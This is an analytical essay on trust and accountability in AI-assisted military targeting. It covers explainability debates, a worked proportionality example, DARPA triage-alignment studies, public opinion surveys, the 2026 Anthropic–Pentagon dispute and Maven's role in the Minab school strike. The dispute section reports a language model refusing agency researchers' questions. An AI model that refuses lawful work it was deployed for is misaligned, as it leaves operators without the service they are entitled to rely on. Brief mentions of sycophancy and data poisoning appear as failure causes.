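Wood's disagreement with advocates of explainability over the decision to deploy is smaller than it seems. He wants engineers to use explanations during design, and they should give the commander their findings as limits on use, such as a warning not to rely on the program near barracks. His point about endless lists applies to explanations of every possible output, but less to an explanation of a general weakness, which may fit in one sentence.

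Wood's argument is strongest on single recommendations, where experiments have found that explanations often fail to improve decisions and can make a wrong answer more persuasive. But while a Patriot crew has about a minute, officers planning a strike on a bridge may have days. The best reply to Wood is that a commander with time should get evidence to check, such as the clearest photograph and the date of each source, rather than have to judge whether the program's reasoning sounds sensible.

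Wood largely agrees that explanations help investigations after a strike. But investigators need more than he discusses, because they have to judge the commander as well as repair the machine. An explanation that engineers produce a month later can't show what the commander knew when he gave the order. Traceability therefore has to cover what was on his screen and what checks he requested, and these records would protect careful commanders and expose careless ones.

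Wood supports his argument with the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. He blames overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system, a poor interface and bad cooperation between units, and argues that explainable AI would not have addressed them. The facts mostly support him. Aegis recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, so they needed a clearer display of a correct reading. But the crew had also linked the airliner to a military identification signal that probably came from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had left. A display that showed where the signal came from might have exposed that mistake, though it would have explained only one input, which is a much more modest aim than explaining a neural network.

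### Whether an unexplained output taints a lawful decision

In the Lieber Institute article, Boothby asks the more basic question of whether an otherwise lawful decision becomes unlawful if the commander relies on an output that nobody can explain. He doesn't give a final answer, but he suggests that the commander's assumption of lawfulness also covers systems that produce such outputs.

This seems right about the system. Commanders already act on sources they can't explain, such as a dog trained to smell explosives or an informant whose motives are unclear. They need good grounds for thinking the source reliable, and test results can provide those grounds for a program. Its output can still have value even if nobody can trace how the program produced it.

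But the assumption doesn't extend to the target. Even if the state has approved a program that misidentifies 1% of civilian lorries, the commander still has to consider whether a particular lorry is one of them. If he could easily send a drone to check and doesn't, the approval won't excuse him. He can also rely on the assumption less after an accident. Boothby leaves accountability aside, but an investigator would presumably ask whether the commander stayed within the approved limits and whether anyone had told him of new faults.

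Boothby also suggests that governments set minimum levels of trustworthiness for different uses. On a scale of 0 to 10, most uses of force might need a high score, and a decision to use nuclear weapons might need a 10. These minimums would help commanders see what standard a system had met. But no test can justify a 10, meaning absolute confidence, because even a perfect record only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, as the earlier example of 300 clean trials shows. Requiring absolute confidence would in practice keep AI out of nuclear decisions, and that may be the best argument for requiring it.

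Boothby would also have testers check whether a system reliably alerts its operator when it isn't working as designed. Causes could include hacking, bias, a misunderstood task or sycophancy (a tendency to tell users what they want to hear). An alert would often be more useful to a commander than an explanation, because the commander could act on it without understanding the fault. Boothby says testers must have a complete list of possible causes, but that is too much to expect when soldiers can defeat a detector with a cardboard box. The commander therefore also needs people who notice trouble that isn't on the list.

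### Trust from training with a system

Wood argues in his 2026 paper that soldiers who work with opaque AI should see themselves as handlers, like the handlers of military dogs. A dog can't explain itself, but its handler has watched it learn and knows when it is likely to misbehave. In his 2024 paper, Wood claims to recognise six kinds of sniffing in his own Labrador, Buddy, including one that means Buddy knows there is food nearby and is trying to reach it first. A stranger with a written description of all six would still struggle to tell them apart.

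Wood wants handlers to join an AI system's training before it reaches the field. They would see its data and mistakes and try to trick it. During operations, they would decide whether using the system in a particular place was safe and lawful, and could refuse to use it. Afterwards, they would help engineers find faults and have a say in retraining. He argues that this would also make responsibility clear, because a handler would answer for what the AI does, much as a dog's handler answers for the dog.

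A commander deciding whether to deploy the lorry program would benefit from such a handler, who might know, for example, that the program gets worse when drivers cover their loads. But the handler's knowledge may go out of date, because some AI systems change overnight, while a dog keeps its habits. If the force buys a language model from a company, the handler probably can't attend its training either. Wood recognises other differences: networked systems can repeat the same error across many platforms at once, and an enemy can poison their data.

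A handler can judge a single recommendation quickly by instinct, which matters in combat. But people develop good instincts only if they regularly find out whether they were right, and in war they often don't. Patriot crews worked with their system every day and learned to trust it too much. Wood cites research suggesting that people who know their pets well don't always predict their behavior correctly, and says that handlers also need some technical knowledge. A handler's unease is a good reason to delay a strike and look again, but her confidence is a much weaker reason to go ahead, because the commander can't check it against anything.

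Naming a handler would also help investigators after a mistake, but it could lead them to blame the wrong person. If a contractor mislabelled the training pictures, the handler may have had no way of knowing. Her responsibility should depend on what she could have noticed and what power she had to stop the strike.

Wood is also less opposed to explanations in his later paper than in his earlier one. He now says they could help a handler who already knows the system well but might also make her ignore her doubts, and he calls for experiments to find out. One experiment could compare how many planted errors handlers reject with and without explanations.

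### A proportionality judgement

Suppose a second sensor has confirmed that the lorry carries rockets. The lorry is parked beside a farm workshop, and the commander uses a program to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. For each place nearby, the program multiplies the expected number of people there by the chance that the bomb would kill each of them.

| Place | People expected | Chance of death for each | Expected deaths |
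|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 4 | 25% | 1.0 |
| Farmhouse | 8 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Road | 2 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 2.0 |

An explanation that shows only the total and a statement of high confidence is no use to the commander, because his staff need to see the inputs to check them. When they see the inputs, they notice that the figure of four people in the workshop comes from counts made at night. It is now noon, and the drone's operator has watched 12 people go in. With 12 people, the expected deaths in the workshop rise to 3.0 and the total doubles to 4.0.

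The list of inputs also shows that the program accounted for the bomb's explosion but not for the rockets on the lorry. If the rockets raised the chance of death in the workshop to 50%, the estimate would rise to 6.0 there and 7.0 overall. A confidence score would not have revealed this omission, because the score could be high even though the program left out the rockets.

The inputs also suggest precautions. Waiting would cut the estimate to 1.0 if the workers leave at dusk and the rockets can't reach the farmhouse or the road, but the lorry might fire or drive away first. A smaller bomb might also help, although it wouldn't make the rockets less dangerous. The commander has to consider such options even if the program approves the original plan.

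Averages can hide risks that matter to this judgement. A strike that always kills four people and one that has a one-in-ten chance of killing 40, and otherwise kills no one, both kill four on average. The program should therefore show the range of likely outcomes, particularly if a school or a clinic might be full.

The program may also rate the target's value, say at 80 out of 100. An explanation might show that it gives every rocket lorry that rating, whether the lorry is about to fire on a crowded town or has broken down with no crew. The commander must judge what destroying this one would achieve today. If the program marks strikes as acceptable up to an expected five deaths, he should know that somebody chose that limit and that the law contains no such number.

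Nobody can calculate the final judgement from these figures. The commander might reasonably find four expected deaths excessive to destroy an abandoned lorry, but not find the same number excessive if the rockets were about to kill many people in the town. He can be wrong about this, and he has to give reasons other than the program's approval.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, tried to simulate how a person and an AI might make this kind of judgement together. In their scenario, planners have an hour to assess a cyberattack on the air defences of a coastal city. The attack might also cut off hospital data links. The model tracks the person's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared understanding of the situation, the person's trust, the AI's authority and the person's workload. Equations describe how each changes over time. For example:

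change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared understanding − 0.25 × uncertainty

The simulation starts with trust at 0.40, shared understanding at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so the AI's authority initially grows at a rate of 0.18. For about half an hour, the person and the AI learn from each other and the proportionality score stays slightly positive. Trust then collapses, the AI loses authority and the score turns negative. The score is positive for only 44% of the time, and Maathuis and Cools conclude that the planners should delay, replan or abandon the attack.

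The 44% figure doesn't show how often real teams would get proportionality right, because no officers took part and the researchers invented the scenario and chose the numbers. If they had doubled the weight on uncertainty, the AI's authority would at first have grown about half as fast. The equation for trust also subtracts a term that seems to stand for the quality of explanations, so better explanations would lower trust. That doesn't fit the paper's description of the term as a guard against poorly justified advice.

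The biggest problem with the simulation is that the expected military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI has. The attack seems less worthwhile when people take back control, even though silencing the air defences would protect the pilots just as much if a person did the planning. The simulation does illustrate one sound idea, that planners should repeat the assessment when conditions change.

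### Plans and predictions

The staff can check the estimate of how many people are in the workshop, but a commander may also ask AI what the enemy will do next or which plan to choose. Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College argues in *From Reliability to Fit* (2026) that reliability is the wrong test for such advice. That test works for a program that identifies vehicles, because someone can in principle check the vehicle and retrain the program if it was wrong. A plan has no correct answer to check against. It may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed by luck despite faulty reasoning.

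Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have right answers, and mysteries, which don't. More data can help solve a puzzle, such as where the enemy's tanks are, but a mystery, such as what the enemy intends, may remain uncertain however much data the staff collect. Pfaff adds that a reliable machine can erode the skills people would need to take over from it.

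He proposes that commanders ask how well the team of people and machines fits its environment. They would check whether the team notices and presents the relevant information, produces plausible explanations of what is happening, and revises those explanations when events contradict them. They would repeat the check in each round of decisions. If the AI predicts that the enemy will retreat and the enemy brings up bridging equipment instead, a team that fits its environment well would question its picture of the enemy as well as its next move.

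Pfaff is right that a test score can't establish that a plan is good. His approach suggests a better use for explanations. A commander can ask what a plan assumes and what would show that those assumptions are false. If the plan depends on a bridge staying open, he can post someone to watch the bridge. After the operation, investigators can judge whether he chose sensibly given what he knew, even if the plan failed.

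But Pfaff gives up on reliability too easily for predictions, many of which do turn out true or false. A staff could record how often a program's forecasts of enemy attacks come true, and so check whether its probabilities are calibrated. They may not collect many cases in a short war, and the enemy may change its habits, but a small record is better than none. "Fit" is harder to measure. Pfaff doesn't say how much fit is enough, so a confident staff could decide that their team fits well and go on making mistakes.

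He compares trust in these systems to trust in one's own senses, and notes that predators don't have to catch all the prey they chase. That standard is reasonable for a plan to outmanoeuvre an army, where a commander can accept some failures. It is a poor standard for choosing targets, because the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to every attack. A good overall record doesn't make up for a strike on a lorry full of farm workers that a simple check would have prevented.

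### What officers trust

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers studying at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare people for senior posts. He reported that they did not automatically trust AI-enabled weapons, and that their trust depended on a system's purpose and on human oversight. These officers are closer to the relevant commanders than the civilians in most experiments are, but they are not a random sample of officers. The survey also asked about hypothetical weapons, so the results can't show whether the officers would recognise a bad recommendation.

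Some of this variation may be reasonable. Wood draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use "trust" to mean that something is reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. An army unit in a major war may want a drone that reliably destroys vehicles, while peacekeepers might find the same drone untrustworthy because it doesn't suit their mission. If testers counted only successful strikes, a drone that often held back near civilians would score lower for reliability, even when holding back was right. An officer who reports low trust in a weapon may doubt that it will work, or expect it to work and worry about whom it will kill. A survey should cover these concerns separately, because better test results might ease the first but not the second.

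## What the public is asked to trust

Armed forces keep most details of their targeting systems secret, so citizens who doubt a weapon usually can't ask for its test results the way an officer can. Hicks said that the American public has to trust the values in each application, but someone who reads about an AI-assisted strike may also trust or distrust several other things.

### The system, the army, the government and the company

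Suppose a citizen reads that the army has struck a lorry that a program identified as military. She may wonder whether the program can tell a military lorry from a farm lorry, whether the soldiers checked the program's label, and whether the army would admit a mistake. She may also wonder whether to trust the government, which decided to fight there and set the rules, and the company, which supplied the model and perhaps limited its use. She can trust some of these and distrust others. For instance, she might believe that the program is accurate and the soldiers are careful, but that the government is fighting an unjust war.

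She needs different evidence about the program, the army, the government and the company. Test results are evidence about the program, and the army's record of investigating its own mistakes is evidence about the army. She can judge the government partly by its laws and its answers to parliament, and the company by whether it discloses faults and keeps to its terms. An explanation of why the program labelled the lorry as it did is evidence only about the program.

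People make some of these distinctions without prompting. In *Public perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in Defence* (Hadlington, Karanika-Murray and colleagues, 2024), members of British focus groups talked about trust in the machine and trust in the military separately. One participant trusted the military "to some degree". Others said that a technology is only as good as the people who create it.

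Since citizens can't inspect a classified system, they depend on people who can, such as legislators with security clearances, government auditors, inspectors and judges. Similarly, the paratroopers trusted the machine that packed their parachutes because they had seen its supervisor jump. Citizens' trust is warranted only if the people who check the system have full access, gain nothing by approving it and are free to report what is wrong. When the Pentagon halved the staff of its operational test office, the public had less reason to trust its weapons, even if none of them got worse.

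Many of Hadlington's participants accepted this dependence. They wanted clearer information about military AI but thought some of it should stay secret so that enemies could not use it. One suggested that citizens can't know military secrets but can know the wider ethical argument. Another doubted that the military would volunteer anything and expected to hear about new systems only through leaks.

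### How values get into a system

Coded limits are the easiest values to find. The lorry program might withhold its label from any vehicle within 200 metres of a site on a protected list, such as a hospital or school. Officers and lawyers choose the sites and the distance. An auditor can test the rule by entering the coordinates of known hospitals, and can compare the list with a separate source. If a health ministry's register has 120 clinics and six are missing from the army's list, the rule doesn't protect those six, although it would pass any test of the software.

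Engineers also build in values when they decide how heavily to penalise each kind of error in training. Suppose they treat missing a military vehicle as four times as bad as labelling a civilian vehicle military. By the earlier rule for weighing errors, the program should label a vehicle military whenever the probability that it is military exceeds 20%. If they reverse the penalties, the threshold rises to 80%. A contractor's engineer may choose this number and think of it as a technical setting. An auditor can ask for it and find out whether anyone responsible for civilian harm approved it.

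If few of the training pictures show farm lorries with covered loads, the program will probably make more mistakes about those lorries, and their drivers will bear more of the risk. This can happen without anyone intending it. Auditors can detect the disparity by comparing error rates for different kinds of civilian traffic.

A program can also imitate the decisions of chosen people. Whoever picks those people picks the program's values, even if nobody writes the values down. Auditors can measure how closely the program copies those people's decisions, but they then have to judge whether the decisions were good.

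The supplier may add its own limits, through contract terms that forbid some uses and training that makes a model refuse some requests. The supplier chooses these limits unless the customer negotiates different ones. Anyone can read published terms, but a military contract may contain secret ones, and only people with access to the military version of a model can test what it refuses.

### Copying a medic's priorities

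DARPA's In the Moment programme studies imitation in decisions where experts disagree. Its main example is triage, in which a medic decides whom to treat first. DARPA's *In the Moment teams begin work* (2023) describes two phases, one about small units in harsh surroundings and one about mass-casualty events. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, a study for the programme, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) quote its goal of algorithms that can decide with humans "off the loop", rather than only advise them.

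*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), by Hu and colleagues, presents triage scenarios that have no agreed answer. Each scenario gives some background, a question and a choice of answers. The answers reflect a high or low level of an attribute such as fairness, risk aversion or moral desert (whether patients deserve treatment). Hu and colleagues chose the attributes from earlier research and interviews with triage experts.

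*ALIGN* (2025), a paper on software for this kind of decision, gives the example of a thief who is more badly injured than the other patient. A language model with no special instructions treats the thief first because his injuries are worse. One instructed to weigh moral desert might treat the other patient first. The software changes a model's priorities through its instructions, without retraining it for each medic.

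To measure a medic's priorities, researchers give her a series of such choices and score her answers. In simplified form, a medic who treats the victim before the attacker in eight of ten cases might score 0.8 for "merit focus". The researchers set a program to a similar score and have it decide new cases. They then calculate an alignment score based on how closely its decisions match hers.

DARPA (2022) planned to show triage professionals the decisions of an aligned program, an unaligned baseline and a human, without saying which was which, and to ask which they would delegate to. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues from the programme's evaluation team, reports results from 64 military medical staff. The four attributes studied were how far a medic considers patients' responsibility for what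 happened, favours her own unit, protects herself from danger, and looks for more casualties rather than staying with the ones she has.

Participants trusted a program more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in their ratings. When they had to delegate to either the aligned program or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. These results are compatible because even a slight preference can be enough to determine most choices between two options. The 85% doesn't measure how many participants would have delegated to either program if they could have kept the decision themselves.

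Smith and colleagues found a similar effect in a pilot study with 263 civilians who had no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI made the same kind of choice as the participant. Trust was lower without explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and the estimates suggest that explanations mattered more, if anything, when participants disagreed with the AI. These results don't support the researchers' claims that explanations raised trust or that they did so especially among participants who agreed with the AI.

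British medics at Colchester and Brize Norton took part in a trial of the programme's methods in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the defence ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, the medics reviewed decisions by another "medic" and said whether they would delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI. This design separates the effect of shared priorities from that of attitudes to machines, but it can't show whether medics would hand over casualties to a system they know is an AI. Dstl described the trial in March 2026 but gave no results.

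Turek (2024), who managed the programme when it began, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm, and hopes the alignment score can establish how much trust is appropriate. That works only if similarity to the medic is a good reason for trust. A program that copied a medic's poor judgement would get a high score, and she might trust it for that reason.

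The best argument for the approach is that armed forces already let medics make these decisions and accept that good medics differ. A program that decides as a particular medic would stays within the discretion her superiors gave her. But she earned that discretion through training, and she can change her mind when she sees the patient. A program with her priorities could also repeat any preference for her own unit at every aid station, even though other medics may not share it.

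Some of the priorities that the programme measures may also conflict with the law. The First Geneva Convention allows a force to prioritise wounded soldiers for treatment only for urgent medical reasons. A program that put a lightly wounded comrade before a badly wounded enemy would break that rule, however well it matched a medic's preferences. Patients, their families and the public also didn't choose the medic whose values the program copied. Somebody accountable to the public would have to decide which differences between medics a program may copy.

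### What people say in surveys

Hadlington and colleagues held their focus groups online between 16 and 25 May 2022. The groups were small, with 20 participants in total according to the paper's abstract but 21 according to its table, and none covered people in their forties. Participants were recruited from a university's databases of research volunteers and from social media. They discussed what military AI might be, whether they trusted it and when its use was acceptable. The study can identify people's concerns but can't show how common they are in Britain.

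Participants were comfortable with AI that processed data, did routine work, disposed of bombs or warned of incoming missiles. They objected to AI that made critical decisions without a human or treated civilians as expendable. In every group, they asked who would be responsible for a mistake. One participant imagined an AI choosing to bomb a compound that turned out to be a school, and asked whether the programmer, the drone's overseer or the other people in the room would be responsible. Better explanations of the AI's choice would not settle who is responsible.

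They also knew that their information was poor. Some said their ideas came from films and they couldn't tell which of the films' weapons were real. They distrusted news reports about military AI too. People in this position can have sound views on accountability and still have little idea whether a particular system deserves trust.

Larger surveys have mostly covered autonomous weapons. The polling company Ipsos surveyed nearly 19,000 adults in 28 countries in late 2020 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban. Ipsos described weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, distinguished them from drones under human control, and asked how people felt about their use in war. Overall, 61% opposed it and 21% supported it. Two-thirds of the opponents said such weapons cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and just over half said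 the weapons would be unaccountable.

These answers are weak evidence of what the public thinks of the lorry program, which leaves the attack to people. They also depend on whether the question mentions a threat. In August 2018 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, surveyed about 2,000 internet users on whether AI should be developed for warfare, and 30% said yes and 39% said no. When the question added that adversaries were already developing it, 45% said yes and 25% said no.

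Michael Horowitz's *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) reports survey experiments in which Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They also became much more willing to use the weapons if doing so would protect US forces.

People can change their answers in this way and still be consistent, since a threat makes it more dangerous to go without a weapon. But the threat doesn't make the weapon any more accurate. An official could raise public support by mentioning China in every speech, without changing the systems at all. Support for having a weapon is therefore poor evidence that people trust it, and no evidence that it deserves trust.

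More recent polling on AI in general suggests that many people want limits. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The question didn't mention weapons, and a threat might have changed the answers. All of these surveys predate the Iran war and the public dispute of 2026 over who may limit the military's use of AI.

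### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's Claude models were already in use on classified US military systems when the company and the Pentagon disagreed over the terms of their use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In February 2026, the company rejected Hegseth's request to drop these limits, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that draws on Al Jazeera and Reuters.

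On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. He barred the company's products from the supply chain for defence contracts, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This went further than ending the Pentagon's own purchases, because it also affected companies that used Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

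The Pentagon's case is partly about reliability. The government told the court that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The government feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described Anthropic's limits more broadly than the company does. In a CNBC interview reported in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said the terms ruled out weapons development and software for managing battles, which defence contractors need.

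There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position. Voters can remove a government but not a company's directors, and a supplier that can veto lawful operations has a power nobody elected it to hold. If the public wants to forbid a use of AI, its representatives can pass a law.

Anthropic argues that it kept a few contractual limits and that the government punished it for defending them publicly. In its view, the appeals court stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to cover any contractor. A supplier's limits can be useful where the law sets none. Legislators wrote many surveillance laws before software could combine and search millions of records cheaply, so "all lawful purposes" may include uses that voters have never considered. A company may also know of faults in its model that make some uses unsafe.

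On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one of the two designations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that she found it invalid under the statute and an unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says the majority saw no connection between that order and the company's advocacy, and attributed it to the company's refusal of a contract term.

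The law in the California case defines risk in terms of sabotage by an adversary. The other law's definition covers manipulation by "any person", which the majority read as requiring no hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought both laws required it. The majority also reasoned that Anthropic's training methods could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to Claude after delivery. By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the delivered model, and the company had resolved the refusals the government cited.

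The appeals court asked whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and it gave him the benefit of the doubt because national security was involved. It did not decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise or how often Claude would refuse a lawful order. Testers could measure part of the risk by giving Claude realistic military requests and counting its refusals, as they count other failures. The results would help an operator decide whether to rely on Claude, but they wouldn't settle who should choose what it refuses.

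Neither side's preferred arrangement gives the public much control. Under the Pentagon's, the executive decides within the law, often in secret, while under Anthropic's a company decides and can later reverse its decision. One company's refusal also has limited effect when the Pentagon has several other suppliers of frontier models. A statute on autonomous weapons and surveillance would bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers. Citizens could read it and, if it were bad, would know which legislators to hold responsible.

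On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expected the court to grant a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

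The court had not ruled as of the last reports before December 2026. The California injunction still blocked the first designation, and the second remained in force. Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", although the Pentagon had reportedly used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

### Trust as a way to win acceptance

The limits in dispute concern what the military may do with AI, and some critics think official talk of trust diverts attention from this question. *Trusting technology to wage war* examines public defence documents on robotics and AI from Britain, the United States and Australia. It argues that the language of trust helps governments adopt these technologies while they say little about whom they will use them against and why.

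The documents offer some support for this. An American strategy says that trust enables rapid adoption, which strengthens the military's competitive edge. Britain's AI strategy aims to ensure that ethical issues and questions of trust do not impede the "legitimate responsible and ethical development of AI". Another British document says that the ministry must be ethical "and be seen to be ethical". The Australian navy states as fact, before any testing, that it *will* develop trusted systems. Several documents contrast trustworthy democracies with less scrupulous enemies, which makes the democracies' good conduct sound like part of their identity rather than something to check.

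Hadlington and colleagues, including a Dstl scientist, similarly warn that public misconceptions could lead to excessive legislation and stall useful research. That could happen, but the participants who asked who would be held responsible for a bombed school understood the problem well enough.

The article on defence documents covers only texts that use the language of trust, so it can't show how much this language dominates military thinking as a whole. It also doesn't test whether the language changes anyone's mind. The texts themselves contain a partial reply to the article's argument. British policy aims for "justified trust", which the government hopes to earn by testing systems and publishing evidence that they work as intended. American documents call for trust appropriate to a system's capabilities. To meet these aims, a ministry would sometimes have to tell the public to trust a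 system less.

The reply addresses doubts about the program but not about the war. Even if good testing shows that the lorry program makes few mistakes, the government could still use it to attack a neighbour without cause. The critics are right that no assurance process will reveal this. But governments can't skip testing weapons just because the political questions are harder, and people who oppose a war also have reason to want fewer mistakes in it.

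### Explanations, audits and investigations

If the ministry wants to earn trust in the lorry program, it could begin by explaining publicly what the program is for, who approves its labels, which places it must avoid and how often it failed in tests. Citizens and legislators could then argue about whether those choices are acceptable, and accuse the ministry of breaking its word if the army later did something else. But the explanation comes from the organisation that wants their trust, and they can't tell from reading it whether it is true.

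An independent auditor with access to the program could compare the protected list with hospital registers, repeat some of the tests and read the army's logs. Suppose she draws 300 strikes at random from the logs and finds that in 12 of them nobody made the second check the ministry had promised. The rate in her sample is 4%, and the rate for all logged strikes is probably between about 2% and 7%. She can publish those figures without revealing a target or a sensor. However, her audit is limited by the access she has, and she can't find a strike that the army never logged. Her results also go out of date when engineers change the software.

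An investigation looks at one event in far more detail than a general audit does. The British inquiry into the Tornado shooting showed how British and American faults combined, which an audit might have missed, and the ministry published a summary of the findings. But investigators usually start with harm that somebody has noticed, so they can't say how often the system fails. If the army investigates ten strikes after complaints and finds errors in six, the error rate for all strikes could still be far below 60%. Errors could also be more common than the number of complaints suggests, if witnesses are dead or can't reach anyone who will listen.

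## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to earlier reports that The Decoder cites, this was the first war in which the US military used AI at scale to select targets. On the first morning, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of the evidence about how far people trusted the AI, and whether they should have, comes from anonymous officials.

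### What Maven did

US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, used the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The system combines more than 150 data inputs, such as satellite images and other surveillance, and staff use it for tasks ranging from finding targets to directing forces. The most detailed account comes from officials involved in the Minab investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg, and appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* summarises public remarks by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, about its use of AI. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports what other senior officials have said.

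In the table, "confirmed" means a named official has said so publicly, "reported" means the claim comes from unnamed officials, and "disputed" means published accounts conflict.

| Point | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI helped staff process large amounts of information quickly | Confirmed | Cooper, in The New Indian Express |
| People had the final say over what to attack and when | Confirmed | Cooper, in The New Indian Express |
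| Maven identified priority targets and helped choose weapons | Reported | Senior officials, in Klare |
| Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes | Reported | Officials involved in the investigation, in Los Angeles Times |
| A language model suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day | Disputed | Conflicting press accounts |

Cooper's statement establishes who had the authority to approve a strike, but not how thoroughly anyone checked one.

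The language model is Anthropic's Claude. War on the Rocks writes that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing targets. These accounts may partly describe different tasks, since summarising the intelligence on a site influences target selection much less than ranking a list of targets does. The figure of 1,000 is also suspicious because it roughly matches the number of targets that US forces hit that day. Unless staff accepted nearly every suggestion, somebody may have confused the number of targets hit with the number suggested.

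US forces also used AI for more ordinary work in the war. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a congressional committee that his troops used AI "bots" to convert top-secret intelligence to a lower classification within seconds so they could share it with drone operators, the Associated Press reported.

### Why the totals don't give a review time

Bloomberg reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 11 March they had hit 5,500, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). War on the Rocks, citing Pentagon data, reports a total of 13,000 strikes over 38 days. All these figures seem to come from the US military, so their appearance in several outlets isn't independent confirmation.

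Strike and target counts also differ, because one target can take several strikes. An Israeli official told the Post that Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, or about 1.8 per target. At that ratio, 13,000 American strikes would mean about 7,400 targets.

Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets gives 86 seconds each, which would be an alarming amount of time for reviewing a strike. But 86 seconds is only the average interval between targets. It would be the review time if one person had started work when the war began and reviewed every target in turn. The working time that people spend on each target is

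average review time = (number of reviewers × hours each spends reviewing) / number of targets reviewed

The public figures don't show exactly how long reviewers spent on each target. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, a German summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that staff reassessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets within days, and that about three dozen people handled the Minab strike. Suppose the same 36 people all reviewed each of 1,000 targets over five 12-hour days. They would have worked 2,160 hours in total, or about two hours and ten minutes per target, with each person spending 3.6 minutes on it. Nobody has published the number of teams, but if ten such teams had divided the list, each person would have had 36 minutes per target.

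According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds more in the weeks before the attack. A target's file might, for example, have received two days of work in 2019 and two minutes in 2026. Averaging those times would hide how brief the last check was, and the last check matters most when a site has changed.

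To work out the review time, outsiders would need to know how many people worked at each stage, for how long, and how many worked in parallel. They would also need to know how many candidates reviewers rejected and when someone last checked each file against new evidence. They should ask for the spread of review times as well as the average, because the average could look adequate even if reviewers worked carefully on 100 difficult files and didn't really read the other 900.

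The same caution applies to intelligence officials' goal, as reported by War on the Rocks, of using Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour. One person would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, but 1,000 people working in parallel could spend an hour on each.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The Minab school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that the school had its own entrance from the street.

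An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which continued to list the site as an IRGC facility. Staff entered the listing into Maven along with other potential targets, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day.

People then reviewed the target in several stages. Lawyers considered whether it was lawful, and specialists estimated the harm to civilians. The commander had to decide whether the intelligence and the precautions were sufficient. According to Berliner Zeitung, the answer to both questions was yes, and investigators found that people throughout the process were very confident that the site still belonged to the IRGC.

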